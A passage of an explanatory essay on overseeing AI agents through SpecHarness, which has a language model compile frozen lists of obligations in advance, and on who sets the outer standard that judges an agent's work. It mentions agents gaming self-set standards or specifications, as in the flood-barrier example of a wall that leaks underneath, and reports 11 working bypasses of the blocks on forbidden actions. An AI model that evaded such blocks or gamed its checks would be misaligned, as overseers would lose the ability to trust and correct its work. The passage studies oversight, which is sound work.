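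SpecHarness used 1.53 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took 1.24 times as long as the agent alone. These figures exclude preparing the obligations and validators. The researchers tried 1,628 ways to get around the blocks on forbidden actions, found 11 that worked, and stopped relying on blocking for the affected routes.

### A language model compiles the obligations

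In the first step of SpecHarness, a language model decides what the agent must do. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the seven agents. A fair objection is that SpecHarness only moves the self-set standard to an earlier stage.

The researchers' main safeguard was to freeze the instructions and settings of the model that compiled the lists of obligations, and then the lists themselves, before any agent started work. An agent that failed could not go back and drop an obligation. The model shared no memory with the agents and saw none of their work. By the definition used here, the standard was not self-set, because the researchers' procedure put it into force.

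A frozen list can still be wrong, and leaving out a requirement has the same effect as deleting a test. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol to write the lists because it found 77 of the 81 requirements they had marked in 14 practice tasks, more than any of the other six models. On the 87 real tasks, it produced 509 requirements, which the researchers compared with the 585 official tests. The model had not seen these tests. Its list contained a requirement of the same general kind for 573 of them, but a close match for only 406 (69%). These gaps may explain some of the bad work that SpecHarness accepted.

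If the compiler and the agent often shared a misreading, SpecHarness should have accepted a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs than of the other agents'. The published percentages imply that it accepted 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 failed runs (46%) and 72 of the other agents' 151 (48%). This is no sign of a shared misreading, but 13 runs are too few to rule it out, and different models may also misread an instruction in the same way.

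A person could check the lists before the agents start. Each list contains about six requirements per task, each linked to the instruction it came from. The reviewer would notice a wrong requirement more easily than a missing one, since finding a missing one means reading the original instructions too. The compiler would still influence the review, because its list would shape what the reviewer looked for.

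### Who writes the outer standard?

All of these methods depend on a standard that the agent did not set. In SpecHarness, the researchers decided which requirements to mark in the practice tasks. Lee and Lee wrote the rules for their automatic check, and whoever runs a sealed audit chooses its hidden cases. Any of these people can make a mistake, so their standards might seem to need checking against a further standard, and so on without end.

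The regress doesn't stop a pass from counting as evidence, because the standard doesn't have to be certain. It only has to pass good work more often than bad, and the overseer can estimate how often it passes each from work whose quality she later learned. The standard's mistakes must also differ from the proposer's, so an outer standard with known faults can be more useful than a careful one that the agent wrote.

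This answers the logical problem but leaves a practical one. The less an overseer understands the work, the more she needs an outer standard and the harder it is for her to write a good one. Suppose a town council asks an agent to design a flood barrier. The councillors want dry streets but don't know how barriers fail. If they require the barrier to hold back four metres of water, the agent could meet this with a wall that lets water seep underneath. They can't submit known bad designs as a test, because they don't know which designs are bad. If the agent asks them to relax a rule about foundations, they can't tell whether the rule was a mistake.

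The council can hire an engineer who doesn't work for the builder. This is often the best answer, but it assumes that the engineer can understand the design. If agents start producing designs that no engineer can follow, another AI system might have to check them, and it could make the same mistakes as the agents.

The council could also accept only types of barrier for which engineers already have reliable tests. Harrison and colleagues compare their problem with the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but certain grammars can be proved unambiguous, and most programming languages have such a grammar. With a similar restriction, the council would have to turn down some unusual designs that were better.

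Sometimes an overseer can judge the result without understanding the method. The councillors can see whether the streets stay dry, and they could keep the old barrier in place until the new one has survived several storms. Keeping the old barrier limits the damage from a bad design, much as capital floors limit what a bank gains from its own estimates. But a severe flood may not come for decades, and some work can't be tried out at all. If the overseer can't test the work or find anyone who understands it, her confidence depends on how much she trusted the proposer before it wrote the standard.
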